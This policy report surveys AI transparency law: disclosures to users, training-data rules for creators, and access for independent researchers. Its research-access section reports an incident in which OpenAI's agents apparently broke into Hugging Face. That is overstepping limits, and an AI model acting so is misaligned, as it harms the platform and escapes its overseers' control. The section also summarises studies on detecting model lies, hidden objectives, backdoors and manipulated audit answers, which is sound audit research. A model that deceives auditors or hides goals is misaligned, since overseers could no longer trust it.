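| Did the developer intend the model for medical use? | Intended uses and general restrictions, published | Intended purposes and foreseen limitations | Intended or prohibited uses, given to the vendor |
| How often is it wrong about medicines? | No information required | Results on standard tests, and precautions on medical questions | No test results required, but the vendor can ask |
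| Does the developer keep patients' messages? | No information required | Whether and how it collects and keeps data during use | Whether user data were a source of training data, given to the vendor |
| Has the model changed? | A new report if the change is substantial | Version, release date and an overview of past edits | Updated documentation, available to the vendor |

SB 53 would help the clinic least, because the catastrophic-risk tests it requires large developers to summarize do not show whether a model confuses two doses of the same drug.

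H.R. 8094 would help more. The clinic could tell from the knowledge cutoff, for instance, that the model may lack information about a drug's withdrawal after that date. But a high score on a standard medical test may come from well-written exam questions with one right answer, while a patient might write two misspelled lines in Spanish and leave out the other drugs they take. The FTC would have to decide how closely the published tests should resemble real use, and no general rule could cover every clinic's patients.

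The documentation required by Article 53 of the EU's AI Act would go to the vendor. A clinic that only buys the finished chatbot would have no right under Article 53 to see that documentation, so it would have to ask the vendor or, if the chatbot counts as a high-risk system, rely on other parts of the Act. If the clinic built the chatbot itself, it would become a downstream provider and could deal with the model's developer directly.

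Under all three, the clinic would still know little about the chatbot it was buying. The vendor writes instructions for the model, may connect it to a database of medicines, and may store conversations on its own servers. Each of these choices can make the chatbot safer or more dangerous than the underlying model. The clinic would need a contract covering patient data, and a trial in which a pharmacist checked the chatbot's answers to real patients' questions.

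### Changes to a model already in use

That trial would be valid only for the version the clinic tested. The developer of a closed model can change it overnight, and neither the vendor nor the patients may notice until the model gives a wrong answer. The 2025 transparency index found gaps in version numbering, which make such changes harder to trace.

Current law and H.R. 8094 deal mainly with recording changes. Under SB 53, a developer can wait until the day it releases a substantially modified model to publish the report on it. The "overview of past edits" in H.R. 8094 would describe changes already made. Signatories of the EU code must update their documentation for new versions of a model and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, but they do not have to keep the old model running.

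None of these texts requires a developer to warn customers before changing a model. With even a week's notice, a vendor could rerun its own test questions on the new version and delay the switch if the answers got worse. Developers could reasonably object to announcing every small adjustment, and some changes, such as closing a security hole, should not wait. A notice rule would need a threshold based on how much the model's answers change. That threshold is hard to write because an update that improves most answers can still make a few worse that matter to one customer.

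### The objection that few people read disclosures

Most people never read the terms of the software they use, and they are unlikely to read a 240-page system card. If they do not, disclosure rules could cost companies money without changing what users do.

Survey evidence does not settle whether users want this information. Bloomberg Government cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI only sometimes or hardly ever, but does not give the sample size. The figure measures distrust, not which facts people want or whether they would read them. An honest report of a high error rate should lower trust, although supporters of H.R. 8094 often argue that transparency will build it.

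A better defence of disclosure is that other people read the documents on users' behalf. In a December 2025 letter to eight AI companies, Senators Britt, Schatz, Lankford and Coons called system cards the closest thing AI models have to "nutrition labels". They argued that continued disclosure after a model's release would help outside evaluators, organizations and governments as well as consumers (Office of Sen. Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025). A hospital purchasing officer who reads a report can protect thousands of patients. A journalist can compare a company's account of its data collection with its advertising, and a consumer group could use the FTC's machine-readable site to build a comparison tool.

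This defence works best when the information is comparable. Food companies measure salt in the same units, but AI developers can choose among hundreds of tests and publish only the flattering results. H.R. 8094 requires "public or industry standard" tests without naming any, so its value to these expert readers would depend on the FTC choosing a common set. The defence is also stronger for businesses, whose purchasing officers can turn down a product, than for individuals. A journalist's article about how long a chatbot keeps conversations protects only the people who hear about it and change their settings.

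Some legal protections work even if users never read a company's disclosures. In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside child-safety audits, as Lau and colleagues report. States can also sue. Florida is asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. But lawsuits are slow and often begin after someone has been hurt. Published disclosures could make consumer-protection cases easier to prove, because a court could compare a company's published description of its chatbot's limits with what it told customers.

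## Creators: which works were used for training

Creators ask a narrower question than users do, which is whether a developer trained a model on a particular novel, composition or photograph. A general account of the training data does not answer it. Without an answer, the copyright owner cannot offer the developer a licence, object to the use or sue over it. More than 25 creators' groups made versions of this argument in *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis' Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). The Authors Guild wants writers to be able to find out who used their books and "demand a license". The Music Artist Coalition said that clarity about what companies use lays the groundwork for winning consent and payment later.

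Suing is especially hard because a US court can order a company to hand over its records only once a lawsuit is under way, and the copyright owner needs some evidence of copying to get that far. With a closed model, nearly all of that evidence is on the developer's computers. The owner can prompt the model to see whether it reproduces the work, but a negative result proves little, because a model can be trained on a work without reproducing it.

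European owners also need the information to enforce an opt-out. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. Once the owner has done so, a developer needs permission to mine the work, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Owners who have opted out cannot tell whether a developer complied unless they know what it copied.

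In the United States, creators who learn that their works were used for training may still not be paid, because courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, which needs no permission. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Trump administration believes such training is lawful and wants Congress to leave the question to the courts. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence in one of the copyright cases. But courts decide fair use on the facts of each case, and the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that good records would help both sides resolve disputes over fair use and licence terms.

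### From datasets to individual works

Two laws already require developers to describe their training data, and two bills in Congress would let owners ask about individual works.

| Instrument | What an owner can see | Smallest thing identified | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 (California) | A summary on the developer's website | A dataset | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Act template (EU) | A summary in a standard form | A large public dataset or a heavily scraped website | In force for new models since August 2025 |
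| TRAIN Act (US) | The developer's records of that owner's works, in confidence | A work | Bills in both chambers |
| CLEAR Act (US) | Notices in a public federal database | A registered work | Senate bill |

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use or substantially modifies one. It has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models, and it reaches back to systems released since January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the twelve topics that a developer's summary must cover:

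- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, as a range or an estimate
- the kinds of data
- whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
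- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
- when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

A developer can meet the copyright item in California's AB 2013 by stating that its datasets include protected material, without naming any works. The statute requires only a "high-level summary", and the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic gave little more than that, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's summary is similarly general, and the company is asking a federal appeals court to block the law. Goodwin's *California's AB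 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) predicts that other developers will probably model their summaries on these early ones.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition. A court would then have to decide how much detail a high-level summary needs.

Developers must disclose more under the EU's template, a six-page form with sections on the model, its data sources and how the developer processed the data (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). They must name large public datasets individually but can describe smaller ones together. They must also name their web crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), give the dates of collection and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped.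 Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

For a creator, the list of domains is the most useful item because it identifies particular websites. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. The researchers also found the summaries hard to locate and some of the wording evasive. For example, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

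By early December the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries. Its preliminary analysis also identified 46 models that should have had a summary but did not. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. The top grades went mostly to small open projects such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 received C and D+. The grades are one research group's judgements, but the missing domain lists clearly depart from the template. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026 and is investigating compliance. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

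### A subpoena for one owner's works

The U.S. Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out which of their works a developer used for training. The owner would file a proposed subpoena with the clerk of any federal district court, along with a sworn declaration of a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer trained a model on the owner's work. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge first weighing the evidence. The developer would then have to promptly hand over copies of the works it used, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" which ones they were.

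The owner does not need to have registered the work, but can ask only about works they probably control. They may not share the records without permission, and a court can punish requests made in bad faith.

If a developer ignores the subpoena, courts would presume that it copied the work unless it proves otherwise. The presumption covers only copying, so the developer could still argue fair use. The bill does not require developers to keep records of their training data. A developer that had discarded its records might have nothing to hand over, and the bill does not specify whether that would count as failing to comply.

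The Senate bill had not advanced since its referral to the Judiciary Committee in July 2025, according to Congress.wiki's *TRAIN Act*. Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House version, H.R. 7209, in January 2026. Both bills and the CLEAR Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The CLEAR Act, clause by clause

Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act (S. 3813) on 10 February 2026. Schiff had introduced an earlier version in the House in 2024 (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators' Work*, 2026).

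The *CLEAR Act*, a US Senate bill, would require anyone who uses a training dataset in connection with training or releasing a generative AI model to file a notice with the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. The bill has no threshold for computing power, revenue or users, so a two-person company that fine-tunes an image model would have the same duty as Google. The notice would have to include "a sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work" in the dataset, and a link to the dataset if it is public. The Register would set the details by regulation, and might accept just a title and registration number or also ask where the developer obtained its copy.

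The bill defines a copyrighted work as one that the owner has registered with the Copyright Office, plus certain sound recordings from before 1972. Copyright arises without registration, so the definition leaves out many drawings, photographs and blog posts, but it gives developers a finite set of works to check against. US owners generally need a registration before they can sue for infringement, and Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026) expects the bill to encourage more of them to register.

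A developer would have to file a notice at least 30 days before first releasing the model, even for free, or using it commercially. The sponsors' announcement mentions only public release, but the bill also covers commercial use inside an organization, so a company would have to file before using an unreleased model in its own business.

The act would also cover existing models. It would take effect 180 days after enactment. The Register would then have 180 days to write the regulations, and developers would have another 30 days to file notices for older models, so those notices could be filed as late as 390 days after enactment. A developer launching a new model before the regulations were ready would have to file a notice without knowing what form it should take.

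Every notice would go into a public online database. The EU has no such database, and each provider publishes its summary wherever it likes. Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, had to find several summaries through an academic survey and the pages where developers post their models.

If a developer used a registered work without filing the notice, the work's owner could sue in federal court. The court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 "for each instance" of failing to file, order the developer to stop using the work until it filed, and make it pay the owner's legal costs. A developer's total penalties could not exceed $2.5 million a year.

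If each omitted work counts as one instance, penalties of $5,000 per work would reach the $2.5 million annual cap after 500 omissions, or sooner if a court set a higher penalty per work. Further omissions that year would add nothing to the total, so a developer that left out five million works would pay at most 50 cents for each. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's threshold for a large developer, the cap equals 0.5% of one year's revenue.

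But the bill does not define "instance". One notice can cover a whole dataset, so a court might count a missing notice as one instance, regardless of how many works it should have listed. The minimum penalty would then total $5,000.

The Copyright Office would keep this money to offset its running costs, and the creator would receive none of it. Snell & Wilmer suggest that the bill may work like a bounty, since the owner recovers legal fees without having to prove infringement. But the owner could win at most the notice and the cost of suing for it, whereas a bounty also pays a reward.

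The court order may worry developers more than the penalty, because the yearly cap does not apply to it. A developer cannot easily remove one drawing's influence from a trained model, so if a court read "using" the work to include offering a model trained on it, the order could keep the whole model off the market. The developer could end that restriction by filing the notice, which is what the bill is meant to achieve.

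Owners could sue only if the developer had used their work and left it out of its notice. They would need evidence of this before suing, and the database would not help. A subpoena under the TRAIN Act could supply that evidence, so the two bills would work better together than either would alone.

### One illustrator's search

An illustrator draws a heron in 2021 and posts the drawing on her own website and on a large portfolio platform. The drawing later appears in a book, and she registers her copyright in it with the Copyright Office. Most of her other drawings are unregistered. Clients have started sending her AI-generated pictures of birds that look like hers, and she wants to know which companies trained on the heron drawing.

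She starts with the California summaries. In its summary, OpenAI says it uses publicly available material and began collecting data around 2018. Her heron drawing fits that description, as does almost every other picture on the public web. xAI also lists public internet data as a source. She can tell from these summaries only that either company could have used the drawing.

The European summaries vary more. The AI Accountability Lab gave these grades to the summaries for some well-known image models:

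| Image model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 (Black Forest Labs) | B | C |
| GPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Midjourney's image and video models | D | D+ |

Bria is the simplest case because it says it trains only on licensed content. If that is true, she can check her own contracts and those of any agency that sells her work. For a model trained on scraped images, a proper list of domains might show that the developer had collected pictures from the portfolio platform. Her own website would probably be too small to make the top 10%. If the developer named the version of Common Crawl it used, she could search that archive for her site. A match would show that Common Crawl had captured the page, but not that the model had trained on it, because developers filter such collections before training.

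She could also write to the developers. The Commission recommends that they tell owners, on request, about the use of works from particular websites, but they are free to refuse.

Under the TRAIN Act, the illustrator could ask for a company's records by swearing that she believed it had used her drawings and pointing to the lookalike birds. She could also ask about her unregistered drawings. If the company kept good records, it should be able to give her a definite yes or no. But she would need a separate subpoena for each developer and could not publish the answers to help other illustrators.

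The CLEAR Act would let her search one database for the heron drawing without asking anyone. If she found it, she would know which developer had used it. If she didn't, the developer might have trained without it, failed to recognize it, or broken the law. She could not use the database to find out whether her unregistered drawings had been used.

### Scale, ownership and secrecy

Developers object that nobody can list every work in a collection gathered from much of the internet, and some observers who don't develop models also have doubts. When the European Parliament asked for an itemized list of copyrighted works, SCL's *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI* remarked that this "doesn't sound entirely realistic". Reconstructing old datasets is harder still. Perkins Coie's *New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure* warns that even AB 2013's general summary may take substantial time for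 a developer that did not keep or document its data.

The reply is that a developer must hold the data as files to train on it, and software can search files. This is convincing for future models, whose developers can log each item as they collect it, as Snell & Wilmer advise them to do now. It is much less convincing for models trained years ago on data the developer has since deleted. The CLEAR Act makes no exception for these older models. Each request under the TRAIN Act requires less work, because the developer searches only for one owner's works, but a popular image model could attract thousands of requests.

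Unclear ownership makes the lists harder to compile. A picture on the web may be credited to nobody or to the wrong person, and it may appear on many sites. The European Parliament's resolution on copyright and AI notes that rights arise automatically and belong to many kinds of holder, so no complete register of owners exists. A developer can still list what it copied, and from where, without deciding who owns it. Under the TRAIN Act, the owner has to come forward and name the work. This is a bigger problem for the CLEAR Act, because the developer would have to work out which items in its dataset had been registered. Copyright Office records identify works mainly by title and author, which is little help with an untitled picture.

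Developers also want to keep their choice of data secret because it affects how good a model is. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources would show rivals what to collect. AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, which the law firm Perkins Coie calls unusual. The European Parliament said in its resolution that merely identifying other people's content does not reveal a trade secret under EU law, but the resolution is a political statement and a court could disagree.

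The strength of this objection depends on who gets the information. A public list under the CLEAR Act could show competitors which publishers' catalogues a developer had used, but not how it filtered the data or what share came from each source. A TRAIN Act subpoena would give a copyright owner more precise information and reveal almost nothing to competitors. The European Parliament suggested that a trusted body, such as the EU's Intellectual Property Office, could notify owners when a developer had used their works. Officials could then check a detailed list without competitors seeing it.

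### Presuming that a developer used the work

French senators have instead proposed changing what each side has to prove in court. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) explains that their bill, which Senator Laure Darcos introduced in December 2025, changes only the rules of evidence and creates no new intellectual property right. In a civil case, a work's owner would have to point to some indication that the developer had plausibly used the work, based on how the company built or deployed the system or on what the system produces. The court would then presume that the developer had used the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

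The illustrator could therefore begin her case with a generated picture that repeated an odd detail of her heron, and the developer would have to disclose its records to defend itself. A general resemblance in style might not be enough. The British Copyright Council's *Rightsholders gain a significantly stronger litigation position* predicts that developers would need full, traceable records of their datasets to rebut such claims. The bill would thus encourage developers to keep records, but it would not require anyone to publish a list of the works used.

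*Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a European Parliament resolution of 10 March, calls for an itemized list of the protected works used in training. If a provider were not fully transparent, courts would presume that it had used any relevant work, and a provider that lost the case would pay the owner's reasonable legal costs. A provider could avoid this presumption by publishing a complete list, whereas under the French bill even one with a perfect summary could face a claim. Members adopted the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (Lacourt, 2026). The resolution does not bind the Commission, which has promised only to explore whether owners need more help getting information.

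The French bill is closer to becoming law. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft legislation, gave it a generally favourable opinion in March (Szczepanski, *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works*, 2026), and the Senate passed it unanimously on 8 April. A National Assembly committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026), but the full Assembly ran out of time to debate the bill the next day (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

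The French developer Mistral and the digital industry body AFNUM oppose the bill, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) reports that industry groups have also warned that some models, which they did not name, could leave France. A Journal du Net column, *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), raises the more substantial objection that developers would have to prove a negative, which it calls impossible, and that lawsuits would multiply.

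A developer with complete records can search them to show that it did not train on the work. This is much harder for a developer that scraped billions of images, because a cropped or renamed copy of the heron could be anywhere in the collection. The bill's effect would depend on how much evidence French judges required before applying the presumption. Almost any illustrator could bring a claim if a similar style were enough, but if judges required a near-copy, the presumption would mainly help owners who already had good evidence.

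## Independent researchers: access to test the models

Independent researchers want to test the model itself, whereas creators want the developer's records. These researchers include academics, nonprofit staff, security specialists and journalists who do not work for the developer. A system card lists the developer's tests and the model's scores, but the developer chose those tests. A researcher may suspect that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa, or that it rates the same CV lower under a different name. If the developer never tested for this, the researcher can find out only by testing the model.

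Other researchers then need to repeat the experiment. If the developer has since changed the model, a different result could mean that the first team made a mistake or that the model has improved. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that replication depends on stable access, which means researchers can keep using the same version after newer ones have replaced it.

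Researchers also want to publish what they find without losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. Testing a safeguard means trying to get around it, which can look like misuse. In a proposal to Congress, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that leading companies' terms of service prohibited safety research. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that researchers had to either wait for access programmes that did not respond or risk losing their accounts.

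Some companies voluntarily help outside researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), Anthropic offered safety researchers $1,000 or more in free credits to use its models, and had given one outside researcher nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI let the public train some of its models further. But companies can end these programmes at any time, and researchers who received Anthropic's credits still had to follow its standard usage policies.

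### From black-box to white-box access

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. Each level includes the permissions of the one above it in this table:

| Level | What a tester can do | What this helps to find | Added risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with safety filters switched off | Harmful answers and the more obvious ways around safeguards | Low, unless the tester misuses a version without safeguards |
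| Grey-box | See the probability of each possible next word and some of the model's internal activity; train the model further on the tester's own data | Abilities that safety training has hidden; more precise estimates of how often something happens | Clues to the model's size and design |
| White-box | Read and change all the internal activity; train the model towards any chosen goal; examine the safety filters separately | Dangerous behaviour that ordinary prompts miss; internal signs of deception | Possible reconstruction of parts of the model, including weights |

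Experts have disagreed about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that audits need at least black-box access, because it provides direct evidence of how a particular system behaves and works regardless of how the system is built. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors who see only outputs miss too much. Testers can't try every prompt, and thousands of prompts may fail to reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the training data, code and internal test results.

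The terms do not yet have fixed meanings. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes training data and development documents in white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues treat them as a separate category. A law granting white-box access would need to list exactly what that access includes.

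The length of access matters as much as its depth. Charnock and colleagues found that testers with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing methods and can't rerun failed tests. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most pre-release evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week.

### An experiment on access, data and compute

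Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether more data or computing power can make up for limited access. They simulated three kinds of audit, training a small neural network (a "probe") to perform each one. They varied how much access the probe had to the model's internals, how many of the model's answers it received and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

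| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access | Yes-or-no answer, then the raw score behind it, then three internal layers | The same | Reply text, then word probabilities, then internal activity at six depths |
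| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Compute (probe's parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between the classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers with a wide range of gaps on artificial data and measured how far the probe's estimates were from the true gaps.

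Data and compute mattered most in this task. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs has little need for access to its internals.

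In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose that input so that the yes-or-no answer flipped but the model's confidence stayed similar. They scored the probe by how well it separated manipulated answers from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

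Internal access was decisive here. A probe with access only to yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains traces of what the model received, which the auditor can compare with the original query. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the final answers.

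For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from an existing collection in which language models had either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model normally gave the right answer to the same question. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no internal access, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. It scored 0.98 with the layer and all 3,000 transcripts.

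These scores fell sharply when the researchers tried the probes on other kinds of lies. With the most data and access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model under pressure gave a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data sometimes made the results on new lies worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

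The experiments are a weak guide to how much access an audit of a frontier model would need. The classifiers each had fewer than 1,000 parameters and took five numbers as input. The language models were real, but the largest had only 72 billion parameters, and the main test used lies the models had been told to tell. A different audit method might also learn more from the same access. Still, the results give lawmakers a reason to vary the level of access by purpose. A study of bias may need a large allowance of queries, while a check on whether a developer has swapped the answers needs some view of the model's internals.

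Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise in which teams tried to uncover a language model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, but a team that could use the model only through its programming interface failed. Even researchers invited to investigate a serious incident may get too little access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

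### Protection for good-faith testing

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people who meet certain conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) asked AI companies to adopt a legal and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed established rules for disclosing security flaws. Under the technical one, it would not close their accounts for this testing. Longpre and colleagues thought it essential that a company not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.

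The EU's code of practice now contains a version of both. Developers that sign its safety chapter, published as *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. Evaluators can also test the versions with the fewest safeguards, and see the models' written reasoning where it exists. The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as they:

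- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
- do not deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law, and limit and delete any they come across
- do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws

That procedure can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. The developer may insist on a longer delay in exceptional cases, for instance if publication would materially increase the danger.

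The EU protection has gaps. The developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and someone who tests a model from an ordinary account may not be covered. Access is for studying systemic risk, so a researcher interested in biased hiring advice might not qualify. Developers can also withhold access to a model if they can show it is as safe as an earlier one. The code gives evaluators current versions of a model but does not require developers to keep old versions available, so it does not guarantee the stable access needed for replication.

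US law protects researchers less. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the researcher-protection project disclose.io, reviewed the federal FRONTIER Act and ten state measures on frontier AI as of 24 August, including the laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of them has a safe harbour for good-faith security research. Several use the phrase "good faith", but only for developers' statements or employees who report dangers.

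Existing federal protections are also limited. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but a defendant cannot enforce the policy in court. An exemption from copyright law lets security researchers bypass digital locks on software. It does not protect them from claims under other laws, such as those against hacking.

The disclose.io review is mainly about people who use AI to look for flaws in other systems, rather than people who test the AI itself. Developers often cannot distinguish either group's requests from an attacker's. Frontier laws require developers to plan for cyberattacks, which gives them another reason to refuse both groups. The review acknowledges that this effect is an inference, since no statute requires developers to block such requests. It suggests adding a sentence to each bill stating that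 nothing in it requires a developer to restrict good-faith security research on systems the user has permission to test. This would reassure cautious developers, but it would not prevent a developer from closing a researcher's account.

### A right of access for vetted researchers

A safe harbour protects researchers who already have access. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online services, goes further by letting researchers demand data that a company does not want to share. Under Article 40(4), researchers who pass an official vetting process can request data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health, and assess the company's response. Article 40(12) gives other researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data already public on the service.

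The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which brings it under Article 40 from January 2027. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect researchers to be able to investigate how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

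It is less clear whether the right extends to the rest of ChatGPT. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may still count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if it does, Article 40 covers access to data. A researcher might obtain records of how ChatGPT answered questions about an election, but the article does not clearly oblige OpenAI to provide a fixed version of the model for new experiments. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that access is also subject to safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets.

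Experience with social media suggests that the right will take time to work. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access even to public data (European Interest's *Commission: Meta and TikTok had violated EU Digital Services Act*). In May 2026 it was still meeting with platforms to support the first requests from vetted researchers (Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*).

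None of the US measures in the disclose.io review gives independent researchers a similar right. The Massachusetts amendment and the FRONTIER Act would give official auditors and evaluators access to models or records, and H.R. 8094 concerns what companies disclose. New York exempts universities from developers' duties but does not give them access to anyone else's model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would remove one possible obstacle to voluntary access, because providing a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation would not count as deploying it and so would not trigger the duties that come with a release.

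### Publicly funded access

Researchers also need money for queries and computing power. If the developer provides it, they may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result because they might need to ask for more. Public funding would avoid that dependence. It would help most with work like the fairness audits, where extra data and computing power improved the results more than access to the model's internals did.

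Two US measures address part of this need. California plans a computing cluster called CalCompute, and *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a federal discussion draft from June, has a section on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a programme meant to give researchers computing power and data. Public computers can run open-weight models, but they can run a closed model only if its developer agrees. A public programme could pay for ordinary access to closed models, but researchers would still have to follow each company's terms of service unless the government negotiated better ones.

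### Does access help rivals copy a model?

Developers worry that research access could help a competitor. For example, a competitor could use distillation, where it sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including the theft of a model and the reconstruction of its abilities. Google supported their report, which draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts from developers, testing organizations and elsewhere.

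The objection is weak for black-box research. Goyal and colleagues note that ordinary access through a programming interface is enough for distillation, and a competitor can already buy that access, so protecting a university's account adds little to the danger. A competitor could pose as a researcher to avoid being cut off, but a safe harbour could require researchers to identify themselves and let developers limit the number of queries.

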